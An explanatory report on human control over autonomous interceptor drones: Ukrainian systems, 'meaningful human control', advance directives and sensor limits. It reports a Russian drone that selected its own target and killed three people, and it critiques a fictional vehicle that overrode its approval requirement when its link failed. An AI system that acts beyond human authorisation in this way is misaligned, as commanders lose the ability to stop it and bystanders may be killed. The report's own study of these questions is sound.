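# Human oversight of autonomous interceptor drones

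## Interceptor drones and the places where a person can decide

An interceptor drone is an uncrewed aircraft that stops another drone in flight. Most ram the target or explode next to it. Some throw a net, and a few fire a weapon, such as the small missile carried by the aircraft in Airbus' *Bird of Prey* (2026). The Ukrainian P1-SUN, a typical cheap model, takes off vertically, then tips forward and flies nose-first at around 350 km/h. It has a small charge in its tip, but pilots say the collision alone is often enough to stop the target, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026).

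Ukraine's armed forces use the most interceptor drones. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the government's defence-technology cluster Brave1, said in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* that more than 150 Ukrainian companies make them. The United States has sent its own model, Merops, to Ukraine and the Middle East. Guards at a military base and police at a public event are more likely to face a small quadcopter than a long-range attack drone, and an interceptor used against quadcopters may survive its mission. The maker of the Interceptor MR told the defence publisher Janes that the aircraft could destroy a small quadcopter and then land.

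Interceptor drones are in demand because of cheap attack drones, above all the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. The Shahed carries a warhead over long distances and crashes into its target. Its exact cost isn't known outside Russia. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* gives $20,000 to $40,000, while UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills* allows for more than $100,000. A Patriot air-defence missile costs over $5 million, about fifty times as much as the drone it shoots down even on the high estimate. An interceptor drone costs roughly $1,000 to $5,000.

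The number of attacking drones matters as much as price. *Drone Saturation*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, put Russian launches at around 130 a week before September 2024 and about 1,100 a week at a peak six months later. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counted 5,131 launches that month. About 40 percent were decoys, which Russia builds from foam and plywood to use up interceptors and overwhelm the detection network. By February 2026, interceptor drones made about 30 percent of Ukraine's kills of Russian drones, an air force commander told Romanenko (2026) in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*. Gulf states and the US military began looking to buy the same technology after an Iranian Shahed hit the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain, according to FPRI's *Better Late Than Never, US and Allies Race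 toward Ukrainian Counter-Shahed Tech* (2026).

SkyFall, which makes the P1-SUN, says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month, and its head of autonomy named trained pilots as the bottleneck, according to DroneXL (2026), relaying a New York Times report. The main practical argument for giving more of the work to software is that trained pilots are scarce and each one, flying by video, handles one target at a time.

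### One interception, step by step

1. Detect. A radar or another sensor registers something in the air.
2. Track. Software joins successive readings into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. People influence detection and tracking mostly beforehand, through where they put the sensors and how they tune them.
3. Identify. The crew, the software or both judge what the object is: a Shahed, a decoy, a friendly drone, a civilian aircraft.
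4. Choose the target. With dozens of tracks on the screen and fewer interceptors on the ground, somebody or something picks which ones to attack.
5. Launch. A person presses a button, or a rule in the software triggers the take-off.
6. Chase. A pilot steers by video, or an autopilot flies towards the point where the two aircraft should meet.
7. Final approach. The drone's own camera or other onboard sensor takes over from the radar. The pilot, or recognition software, finds the target in the picture and steers onto it.
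8. Strike or break off. The drone hits, or it turns away because a person cancelled, the software lost the target, or the identification changed.

Real systems do not always follow this order. Some crews launch the interceptor first and choose a target while it circles. Identification can also happen twice, first on the radar track and again at close range. The second look is usually better, so it matters a great deal whether a person or the software gets it.

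Two ways to keep a person involved in the decision to attack are confirmation and veto. With confirmation, the system attacks only after a person approves that particular engagement ("human in the loop"). With a veto, the system attacks unless a person stops it in time ("human on the loop"). If the operator is busy, asleep or cut off, a system that needs confirmation does nothing, while one that relies on a veto goes ahead with the attack.

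With preset limits, people instead fix the area, period, type of target and maximum number of attacks before switching the system on. They may do little else, as a Swedish ground-attack test in January 2026 shows. A BAE Systems drone found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. People had defined the mission, pressed start and kept a pilot on standby who never stepped in, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). An air-defence crew could similarly limit an interceptor to a block of airspace. One system can use all three arrangements at once, and several combine two.

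### Two Ukrainian systems of 2026

On 8 June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced an interceptor system that had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* names the maker as MaXon Systems, a start-up in the Brave1 cluster. According to *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the operator follows targets in real time, selects one and gives the command to engage. The system then guides the drone to the target, identifies it and attacks it.

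MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, described the sequence in more detail in an interview summarised by DroneXL (2026). A first button launches the interceptor, which climbs to a set altitude and waits. The operator watches radar data at a control station, selects an incoming Shahed and presses Start. The operator may also choose the speed and manner of approach. The drone flies towards the Shahed on autopilot, using beacons and onboard sensors because jamming often blocks satellite navigation. On the last stretch, software from an unnamed Dutch company finds the target and steers the drone into it. UNITED24 Media adds that the operator can cancel the attack at any moment.

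The operator therefore approves the interception early and can cancel it later. Pressing Start approves a radar track up to 30 km away. At the drone's pursuit speed of 200 to 250 km/h, covering 30 km takes at least seven minutes, and nothing examines the object up close until the end of the flight, when the drone's software does. The ministry does not say what the drone does if the object is not a Shahed. UNITED24 Media mentions the power to cancel but not what the operator can see by then. If the operator still sees only the radar track, the power to cancel is of little use.

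With LITAVR, which the Ukrainian company F-Drones showed in July 2026, the human decision to strike comes near the end of the interception. InternetUA's *Без пілота від злету до перехоплення* (2026) describes a drone that takes coordinates from a radar, launches on the operator's command, calculates its own path, catches up with the target and locks on. A few hundred metres from the target, it slows down and follows until the operator confirms the strike, then finishes the attack by itself. It destroyed an aerial target this way in the company's field trial. In July, combat trials of the new version were planned but had not begun.

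In principle, the LITAVR operator has more information when deciding, because the drone has caught up with the target and the target's behaviour over the whole chase is available. How much this helps depends on what the screen shows. InternetUA describes a two- and three-dimensional display of the drone, the target and their paths. If that is all the operator has, the late confirmation adds new information about the object's location but not its identity. A live camera picture would let the operator identify the object a second time.

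Waiting behind the target also takes speed to spare. Ukraine's defence ministry gave 350 km/h as the top speed of the earlier LITAVR, which is ample against a propeller-driven Shahed cruising at about 185 km/h. The jet-powered versions fly at 400 to 500 km/h, by DroneXL's figures, and Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) puts the newest at up to 600. An interceptor cannot loiter behind something that is pulling away from it. Katola (2026), in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*, reported that a third of the jet Shaheds evaded interception in October. Against those targets a follow-and-ask design would need a much faster aircraft, or would have to ask earlier, when the operator knows less. (MaXon's interceptor tops out at 300 km/h, so it has the same problem with the chase itself.)

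F-Drones says its operator can sit practically anywhere in the world that has a suitable control channel. This keeps crews out of danger, but it also makes the operator's confirmation depend on that data link. In October 2026 SpaceX restricted Ukrainian forces' use of its Starlink satellite terminals without warning. When the company lifted the restriction, Fedorov said that strike drones and interceptors should be able to fly again (Костенко, 2026, *Наші перехоплювачі знову зможуть збивати дрони*).

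The P1-SUN is somewhere between the two. In the demonstration that DroneXL relayed, the pilot flew by hand towards a decoy until its shape was clear on the screen, told the software to follow it and let go of the controls. Finally, the pilot pressed the button for the strike. This takes more human work than either MaXon's system or LITAVR, and the pilot sees the target before approving anything.

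### What "95 percent automated" measures

Nearly all reports of Fedorov's announcement said that the June system automates 95 percent of the interception process, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. The ministry has not explained how it arrived at that figure. DroneXL's account of the Kharkiv test gives a different measure of how much work the machine does, "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making minor corrections by hand.

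Neither shows who decides. If software performs seven of the eight steps above and a person chooses the target, the process is 87.5 percent automated, yet a person has still picked every object that the system attacks. If software instead picks the target and orders the launch, and a human pilot is told where to go and flies the chase and the final approach, the process is far less automated, but software has made the most important choice unless the pilot is free to refuse.

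Much of the coverage confused flying without a pilot with operating without human control. TechRadar's *First UAVs that can stalk and kill Russian Shahed drones autonomously* opens with interceptors that destroy Shaheds "without human controls", then notes two lines later that the human picks the target. According to the minister's statement, reported in Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions*, the operator selects the target and authorises the engagement, so "without a pilot" would have been accurate. UNITED24 Media makes the opposite mistake and overstates human control when it describes the power to cancel, which is a veto, as a "human-in-the-loop" safeguard.

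### How autonomous the interceptors in service are

Most interceptor drones are flown manually, according to an assessment in *Ukraine's air defenses*, from the Washington think tank CEPA. SkyFall's drones had made thousands of interceptions by June 2026, but the company counted only dozens since the previous November in which AI had helped, DroneXL reported.

Hrytseniuk's account is harder to interpret. Asked in May 2026 how Ukraine uses AI, he said that a person sometimes has to confirm, but "mostly we use human-on-the-loop", with people able to arm, disarm and cancel, because waiting for a human decision takes too long. He added that interceptors hit far more Shaheds that way, but gave no figures. He may only mean that the pilot does not have to approve the last seconds of an attack that he or she began, which would fit what the manufacturers describe. He could also mean that some systems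 start attacks on their own and people can only step in to stop them. He did not name a system, so it is unclear which he meant.

Apart from that remark, the makers and officials quoted here all describe a person choosing the target, ordering the attack or approving the strike. Airbus calls its engagement process autonomous but also says that the operator stays involved. SkyFall is testing automatic launch on radar detection. In October Fedorov, who by then had left government and was working with a private team, said that the developers of a new interceptor wanted it to find and attack Russian drones without an operator, according to InternetUA's *Федоров розповів про новий український перехоплювач* (2026). This was a goal for a drone that had just made its first two kills. On this evidence, no interceptor drone known to be in service attacks without a person choosing the target, which is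 the capability that defines an autonomous weapon system in US policy.

The reason is probably not technical, since attack drones, which hit people and things on the ground, appear to have attacked without human confirmation already. After a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, analysis of the wreckage showed that it had selected its own target, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight in a test around mid-2024. DroneXL interprets the industry's statements to mean that human confirmation has become an ethical choice.

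The performance of these systems is much less certain than the announcements suggest, because nearly all the figures come from manufacturers and ministries. President Zelensky has put the average success rate of interceptor drones at 68 percent. TECH WARS, a newsletter by the defence technologist Marc Lange, estimates from anecdotal evidence that it takes about five interceptors to bring down one Shahed, which would be a success rate of 20 percent per interceptor. Both figures could be right if the official rate is the share of targets brought down and the newsletter's is the share of interceptors that succeed, but nobody has published the definitions. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre en Ukraine 2025-2026*, a French analysis, cites independent estimates that Ukraine's reported overall interception rates are 10 to 25 percentage points too high, and warns that decoys distort the totals.

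Lange (2026) is blunter about autonomy. He writes that few or no target drones come down at most interceptor demonstrations, because the sensors and recognition software are hard to train and easily fooled. He is one practitioner, and he has a business testing such claims. But TechRadar found no independent technical assessment of the June system, and when MaXon's operator presses Start, they hand close-range identification over to software of unknown accuracy.

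The operator's role in any of these designs should be judged by whether a different human decision would have changed the outcome. If MaXon's operator never presses Start, the Shahed flies on, so that decision clearly matters. Several minutes later, the interceptor may be closing on something that is not a Shahed. Whether the operator can still change the outcome then depends on what the screen shows, how many seconds are left, whether the operator is inclined to doubt the machine, and whether the order to break off reaches the interceptor.

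## What counts as control: approving each interception or setting limits in advance

Asking whether a different human decision would have changed the outcome doesn't settle whose decision counts. MaXon's operator decides about one Shahed, while an officer who permits a unit to attack anything the radar classes as a Shahed, at night, over a given district, has decided about every Shahed the radar identifies there at night. Researchers and officers have argued for more than a decade about which kind of decision keeps a weapon under human control. They mostly discuss autonomous weapons in general, so their ideas need some adapting to apply to interceptor drones.

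### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons, and by 2014 the concept was a central theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*. Article 36 included the word "meaningful" to exclude cases where a person presses a fire button on a computer's prompt without understanding the situation. It argued that such a person does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

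Two American defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, tried to define "meaningful human control" in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They said the operator must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Much of what they require happens long before anyone uses the weapon, because designers must also build and test it, and the armed forces must train its operators, so that control works in practice.

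Definitions multiplied after that. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements that most of them share, drawing on work by Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020):

- Operators have enough training, experience and clear information to make informed decisions.
- They have a way to intervene, by changing the system's settings, switching it off or stopping it from attacking a particular target, and enough time to use it.
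- The system behaves predictably and reliably, and its makers have tested this extensively.
- An accountability framework covers the weapon's whole life, from design to retirement.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each attack. The power to veto an attack would satisfy the second element if the operator had time to understand the situation and stop the attack.

The list also does not explain why these things add up to control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered an explanation in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starting from a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. As Liu and Xu explain that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A driver who speeds to work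 would still brake for a child in the road, so that driver's way of deciding responds to reasons, but a driver having a seizure would not brake whatever the reason.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people and machines and proposed two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing in one interception

Tracking means that the behaviour of the system, which includes the people who operate it, follows the relevant human reasons and facts. If those reasons or facts were different, the system would do something different.

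In an interception with MaXon's drone, the reason to attack might be that a Shahed is carrying a warhead towards a city. Reasons against attacking might be that the object has a crew on board, that it is a decoy and interceptors are running short, or that the wreckage would land on a hospital. To find out whether the system tracks these reasons, we can change one fact at a time and ask what would happen.

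- The object is a helicopter. If the drone's recognition software finds no Shahed in the camera picture and the drone turns away, the system has tracked this fact. If the drone flies into whatever it finds there, it has not.
- The object is a decoy with a Shahed's outline. The software would probably accept it. An operator might reject it beforehand if other intelligence showed that the wave was mostly decoys.
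- The Shahed is passing over a hospital. Nothing in the public descriptions of the drone suggests that its software considers what is on the ground. An operator with a map could wait half a minute before pressing Start.

Tracking depends entirely on the operator in the hospital case, but it may depend entirely on the software in the helicopter case, because the operator chose the target minutes earlier from a radar track. So a system can fail to track an important reason even though a person pressed the button, or track it well without anyone pressing it.

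Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and what its effects may be, and to accept that others may justly hold them accountable for it. MaXon's operator knows the local airspace and chose the target, but may not know how often the Dutch recognition software mistakes one aircraft for another. The software's developers may know its error rate on their test footage, but not what flies over Kharkiv on a given night. A unit commander could know both if somebody passed on the test results. Otherwise, each person has only part of the necessary understanding and nobody meets the condition, even when the interceptor hits the right target.

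The theory is more useful for finding gaps in control than for defining how much control is enough. It does not specify how many reasons a system must track or how well the responsible person must understand the system. It also does not settle whose reasons take priority when the air force wants a Shahed shot down at once and the city below would prefer it shot down over fields.

### The case for command

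If a system can follow human reasons without anyone approving each attack, individual approvals may be the wrong test of control. Hepworth and colleagues argue this and want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command".

The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. Command covers responsibility, authority and decisions about what a force is to achieve, while control is the narrower task of making sure subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armies say they practise "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, then leaves the execution to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines by giving a drone a purpose and limits and letting it work out the rest.

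Critics of close supervision object on practical grounds. If a system depends on a constant link, the enemy can jam it. Waiting for a person to approve each interception wastes the speed that made the drone attractive. They also see little point in buying an autonomous system and then supervising it so closely that its autonomy goes unused.

The point about jamming matters most for interceptors. The Stockholm start-up Nordic Air Defence publicly demonstrated a half-kilogram interceptor this summer that can operate without a data link, according to Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* (2026). Once such a drone is flying in radio silence, nobody can veto its attack, so people can control it only before launch.

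#### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023) reached a similar position in *Meaningful Human Command* by considering how long deliberation takes. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, accepts that soldiers can train themselves to react faster, but argues that careful deliberation cannot be sped up. If the machine acts too quickly for deliberation, people should deliberate earlier and write down the result.

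Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want or refuse in case they later become unable to decide. An advance control directive would similarly set out instructions for a weapon in advance. It would describe the machine, its weaknesses, and the terrain and weather it is fit for. It would also state the missions and parameters the commander authorises, the commander's goals, the risk the commander will accept, and the legal obligations. It would separate the manufacturer's accountability from the commander's and require the machine to keep records for later review.

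Most of the work is done in preparation. A commander runs the system through simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They slow the simulation of a fast system until a person can examine each decision, so a one-minute interception could take an afternoon to review. They also decide what the system must not do. The commander then signs the directive. Higher commanders need at least a working summary of the key decision points, because they accept ultimate responsibility. Devitt mentions drone defences around a perimeter as an example of what such a commander might set up. She argues that anyone who thinks an autonomous weapon is justified should have to set out the justification in a directive, but she does not endorse any particular weapon.

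Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and it is very hard to discuss in advance every form it might take. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a small set of functions and will not change their minds about the agreement.

A patient's advance directive can go wrong because the patient comes to want something else or because nobody foresaw the situation. Planners who set a machine's limits in advance avoid the first problem but not the second. In a situation nobody foresaw, a machine that follows its limits perfectly may do worse than one that doesn't.

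#### What happens at the edge of a limit

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story in which an unmanned ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital along a partly covered route. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. The vehicle slows down on a dusty track, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and only reports the delay. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7 percent, so the vehicle requests approval, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out halfway through and approves it.

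The paper treats this as a success because the vehicle understood the purpose and used its initiative. That is reasonable for a rescue vehicle, but the same design would be alarming in an interceptor. Suppose an interceptor must ask before it attacks beyond a river, because refugees are moving on the other side. It follows a Shahed across the river, the link fails, and it attacks without asking because it reasons that the purpose of the mission is to stop Shaheds. A limit that the drone can override when the link fails is weakest under jamming, when nobody can intervene.

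Hepworth and colleagues also use the story to justify a higher assessment of what machines can do. Bunker (2020) answered "yes and no" to whether machines can follow a commander's intent or show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues now answer yes, though they describe initiative as "functionally bounded". The good behaviour of an invented vehicle is weak evidence for this. The practical argument about jamming still holds without the story, but it is a better argument for fixed limits than for machines that interpret their orders.

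### Preset limits in a real test

The Swedish test of January 2026 is a closer guide to what preset limits do, although it involved a strike drone rather than an interceptor. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a human-drawn map to choose its target. According to Костенко, the standby pilot had a link to the drone throughout, so the test is better evidence that the drone could manage without help than of what happens when help is impossible.

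The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the system chooses a target, but on a different airframe, so it may describe a different flight. A camera and a small onboard computer detect and classify vehicles. A formula scores each vehicle using priorities that people set for the mission, and the drone pursues the one with the highest score. Scores change as new detections come in, so the drone can switch to a higher-scoring vehicle during the flight without human approval.

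People set the criteria for a valuable target, and the software chose the object on the range that best met them. An interceptor battery with the same arrangement would rank incoming Shaheds by, say, speed and distance from a power station. The weight given to each factor would determine which targets the battery deals with last. Somebody would make that serious decision at a desk, possibly weeks before the attack.

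Preset limits also differ in how reliable they are. Limits on area and time are simple because the system only compares its position with a boundary and its clock with a schedule. A designer can put these checks outside the AI. BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* describes drones with a geofence, or virtual boundary, that the AI controller can neither override nor access. But a geofence works only if the drone can determine its position, and an interceptor needs another way to do that if jamming cuts off its satellite navigation.

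A cap on the number of attacks is also easy to enforce. Since most interceptors destroy themselves, the cap belongs in the launcher's software rather than the drone's.

Limits on the type of target are much less reliable, because they depend on software recognizing the target. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence. That figure measures how well the image fits the software's model of a truck. It is little evidence of a real enemy truck if the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels, or if fog makes every vehicle look like a truck. Scaleout reports that heavy fog caused problems for its detection models in Sweden, and warns that camouflage and new kinds of target will make the models worse over time.

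Scaleout's remedy is to retrain the models and send new versions to the drones without manual intervention. But an order to attack only "Shaheds" covers, in practice, whatever the current version of the software recognises as a Shahed. Updating the software therefore changes the preset limit that a commander tested and signed, even though the wording of the order stays the same. A directive of the kind Devitt proposes would need to name the software version and lapse when a new version replaces it.

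Weapons have long worked within preset limits. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself, Костенко notes. This is hard to reconcile with Hepworth and colleagues' claim that it would be difficult to point to a fully autonomous weapon in successful use today. However, the Harpy's target type is unusually easy to specify because radar transmitters can be detected by their own signals. A Shahed has no signature that distinctive, and from a distance it may look like any other slow object at low altitude.

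### When approving each shot adds nothing

An alternative is for a person to approve every interception. Whether this helps depends on what information the person has that the software lacks.

An operator who sees only a moving dot and the software's label can reduce the number of interceptions by refusing some, but can't make them more accurate. Suppose the software labels 100 tracks as Shaheds, and ten of them are something else. An operator who approves every track sends interceptors at ten wrong objects. A more cautious operator who refuses one track in ten will, on average, refuse nine Shaheds and one other object. Of the 90 interceptions that go ahead, nine will be aimed at the wrong object, which is still 10 percent.

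To do better, the operator needs information that separates the ten from the ninety, such as a camera picture, a flight plan, a phone call from the airport, or the knowledge that crop-spraying aircraft work that valley at dawn. With this information, even a quick approval can be valuable, but an operator who lacks it would do no better than a rule that approves every track with the right label.

Too little time can make an approval meaningless in the same way, because operators can't use information they have no chance to take in. So can the organisation, if refusing a target leads to an awkward conversation with a superior and approving it has no consequences for the operator. Devitt warns of both when she describes consent that has become "a box ticking ritual" and commanders who receive only the information that suits someone else's agenda. In her view, such commanders have not really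 made their own decision. She adds that people who are used to a machine outpacing them may decline to intervene, even when things seem to be going badly, to avoid blame. Control by veto is especially vulnerable to this reluctance.

An empty approval can also do harm, because it puts the operator's name in the log. If the strike goes wrong, the operator can be blamed even though they could not have known better. Devitt uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator in this position, who takes the blame as the front of a car takes the impact of a crash.

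Operator approval can be useful when the operator knows something the software does not. But an outside observer sees a person pressing a button whether or not the operator has that knowledge.

### A rescue helicopter enters the zone

Preset limits fail in a different way. For example, the commander of an air base under regular Shahed attack might authorise the interceptor battery one evening to launch by itself within limits. The limits are sensible, and no friendly aircraft are due to fly that night. During the night, a military rescue helicopter is diverted to collect an injured driver and crosses the boundary. Its identification transmitter is off because the crew has been flying near the front.

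| Preset limit | The commander's setting | The helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Within 10 km of the base | 10 km away and approaching |
| Height | Below 1,000 m | 150 m |
| Hours | 20:00 to 06:00 | 02:10 |
| Target type | Flying at 150–250 km/h, no identification signal | 220 km/h, no signal |
| Number of attacks | At most five | None so far tonight |

The helicopter meets every criterion, so an interceptor takes off. If it flies straight at the helicopter at 250 km/h, the two close at 470 km/h and meet in about 77 seconds.

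The limits were set on the assumption that nothing friendly would be flying, which stopped being true when the rescue service diverted the helicopter. Nobody has broken a rule and the software has not malfunctioned. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the tracing condition may be met, because the commander understood the system, signed the authorisation and will answer for it. The tracking condition is not met, because the system cannot respond to the most important reason not to attack.

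Tighter limits help only to a degree. The cap of five attacks would limit the damage from a runaway battery, but it would not protect the first helicopter. A smaller zone would leave less time to correct a mistake once something had entered it. Shorter authorisations are better, because if the commander has to renew permission every hour, someone will ask each time what else is flying. But the helicopter in this case could still arrive ten minutes after a renewal.

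Three other measures would each have a fair chance of saving the crew, and each adds new information after the commander has set the limits. Rules could require the rescue service to call the battery before any flight, where a duty officer could suspend the authorisation at once. This is inexpensive, but it relies on a person remembering to call at two in the morning. The interceptor could take a second look at close range and turn away from anything that does not look like a Shahed, which relies on recognition software working in the dark. Or the battery could hold its fire and refer the decision to a person whenever an object departs from the scenarios in the directive. Devitt similarly writes that an autonomous system should identify differences between what it senses and the baseline data in its directive. The battery could detect such a difference only if the baseline were detailed enough,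 including, for instance, a Shahed's usual heading and height as well as its speed.

A person approving each launch would not necessarily have done better. An operator who sees a dot at 220 km/h with no signal, and has had no call about it, would naturally approve, but one who has heard about the road accident or has a camera on the object will refuse. The commander's limits and the operator's approval therefore help prevent different mistakes. Limits rule out whole categories of attack in advance, and still apply when the operator is tired or the link is down. Approval can catch an exception that the limits let through, but only if the operator hears about it.

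The commander should decide beforehand what the interceptor does if it needs an answer and none comes, and write that down. It is probably the most consequential line in the directive. Hepworth and colleagues' rescue vehicle carried on without an answer. An interceptor should turn away in case the object is a helicopter. But if the object is a Shahed and the interceptor turns away, people on the ground may die, and an enemy who learns of the rule will jam the link to exploit it. A commander could reasonably choose one rule for a battery beside an ammunition depot with no civilian traffic and another for a battery beside a city hospital.

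### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Critics have objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" for almost as long as it has existed. The United States calls it subjective and ambiguous, Liu and Xu report, and it has no agreed definition and no place in existing humanitarian law. Devitt finds "meaningful" contentious for similar reasons and notes that some people ask why "control" alone is not enough. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues.

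The objection is a strong one for an engineer, because nobody can build a console to the requirement that control be "meaningful". A manufacturer could claim that any button meets the requirement, and the critic would have no measurement with which to dispute the claim.

One reply is that the phrase was useful because it was loose. Liu and Xu argue that it gave supporters and critics of autonomous weapons a common position, and that they now disagree mostly about how to achieve it. This somewhat understates the disagreement. Whether a commander's decision the night before can replace an operator's decision at the time is a question about what control is, and the helicopter case shows that lives can depend on the answer.

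Law often works with broad standards. Courts judge whether an attack was proportionate by asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and they work out what that means case by case. Devitt discusses this standard in connection with a commander's own judgment. The comparison with interceptor drones is limited because a court has the facts and plenty of time, while someone buying an interceptor system has to decide beforehand whether it is good enough.

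The alternative terms are no more precise. "Context-appropriate" does not specify what each context requires. "Meaningful human command" keeps the disputed word "meaningful", and the two works that use the phrase mean different things by it. Devitt bases it on a detailed directive written in advance, while Hepworth and colleagues base it on a general statement of intent that the machine interprets.

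The most useful response to disputes over the phrase "meaningful human control" is to look at what the people who use it ask for. Their requirements overlap a good deal and are far easier to check than whether control is "meaningful".

### Five conditions

The following conditions come from that overlap. They apply to whoever makes the decision that is supposed to count as control, whether an operator who approves each interception or a commander who set the limits in advance.

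1. Independent information. Peter Asaro (2012), whose test Devitt places at the head of her chapter, requires the person who verifies targets and starts an attack to be well informed. The definitions that Hepworth and colleagues review add that the information must be clear and reliable. Neither says outright that it must be independent, but Devitt makes the point about combining evidence: several sources protect against deception only if they do not share the same weakness. For an operator, at least some of the information has to come from somewhere other than the software whose judgment the operator is checking.

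2. Understanding of the system. This is half of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, and the reason why Horowitz and Scharre ask for testing and training. Devitt spells it out for commanders, who should know how the machine reasons, what it can do and under what conditions it halts. For an interceptor, they should also know what it tends to mistake for a Shahed.

3. Enough time. Asaro asks for time to deliberate. Liu and Xu cite a definition by Boardman and Butcher (2019), under which people can make informed choices soon enough to influence the system and prevent harm. A commander who writes a directive can take days over it. An operator has whatever the target's speed and distance allow.

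4. Power to change the outcome. Ekelhof's and Eklund's shared elements include a way to modify the system, switch it off or stop a particular attack. Liu and Xu insist that the human choice must actually take effect: if a doctor corrects a diagnostic program, the correction has to go through. An interceptor's cancel button meets this condition only if the order reaches the drone and the drone can still turn away. A commander's limits meet it only if the software cannot set them aside.

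5. Clear responsibility. The other half of tracing is that at least one person can fairly be called to account. Devitt wants to tie each action in war to specific people. Hepworth and colleagues would rather secure accountability at the level of the whole military unit, which suits the way armies work but makes it easier for everyone involved to have been responsible for something else. For interceptors, the stricter version is the safer one to adopt: before the system is switched on, a named person accepts responsibility for the limits, and another, or the same one, for each attack that needs approval.

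## How the sensor picture is built and what the operator can check

Operators in an air-defence post have little independent information, the first of the five conditions. Almost everything they know about a distant object comes from sensors, and software has usually combined and labelled the sensor data before it appears on the screen. An operator's chance of catching a mistake depends on which sensors contributed, how the software combined their readings and how much of the original data the screen still shows.

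### What each sensor adds and misses

The EU-funded COURAGEOUS project, which develops test methods for police forces, examined 144 counter-drone systems for *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025). Radio detectors were the most common sensor, in 64 percent of systems, ahead of radar (55 percent), ordinary cameras (47 percent), thermal cameras (35 percent) and microphones (10 percent). Just over half of the systems relied on a single detection method, so their operators can't check a detection against a second type of sensor.

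Radar sends out radio waves and measures the reflections. It works day and night over a wide area, and gives an object's distance and its speed towards or away from the antenna. Small drones reflect about as much as birds do, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026), and birds can fly at the same speed on a similar path. A drone's spinning propellers help distinguish it from a bird because they add small frequency shifts to the reflection (the micro-Doppler signature). But the radar needs fine enough frequency resolution to capture these shifts, according to *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024).

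Radio detectors pick up the signals between a drone and its controller, sometimes from behind obstacles, and can often identify the model. They can't detect a drone that flies a programmed route without a radio link, and they can report a drone when none is there. The detector in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) had a balanced accuracy of 99.2 percent, which is the average of its accuracy on connected drones and on background signals. But when the researchers switched on only a controller, it confirmed a drone in 30 of 60 scans. They tested three commercial models indoors from about two metres away, so the rate outdoors could be quite different. The same error could easily happen at a public event if somebody switched on a controller without flying a drone.

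Images from ordinary cameras are the easiest evidence for people to interpret, as long as there is enough light and no fog. Software often confuses small, distant drones with birds, buildings and clouds, as *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) notes. *SimD3* (2026) trained two detectors on a mixture of real and computer-generated images, then tested them on real drone images. The standard detector found 58 percent of the drones, and 74 percent of its detections were correct. For a modified version, the figures were 73 and 90 percent.

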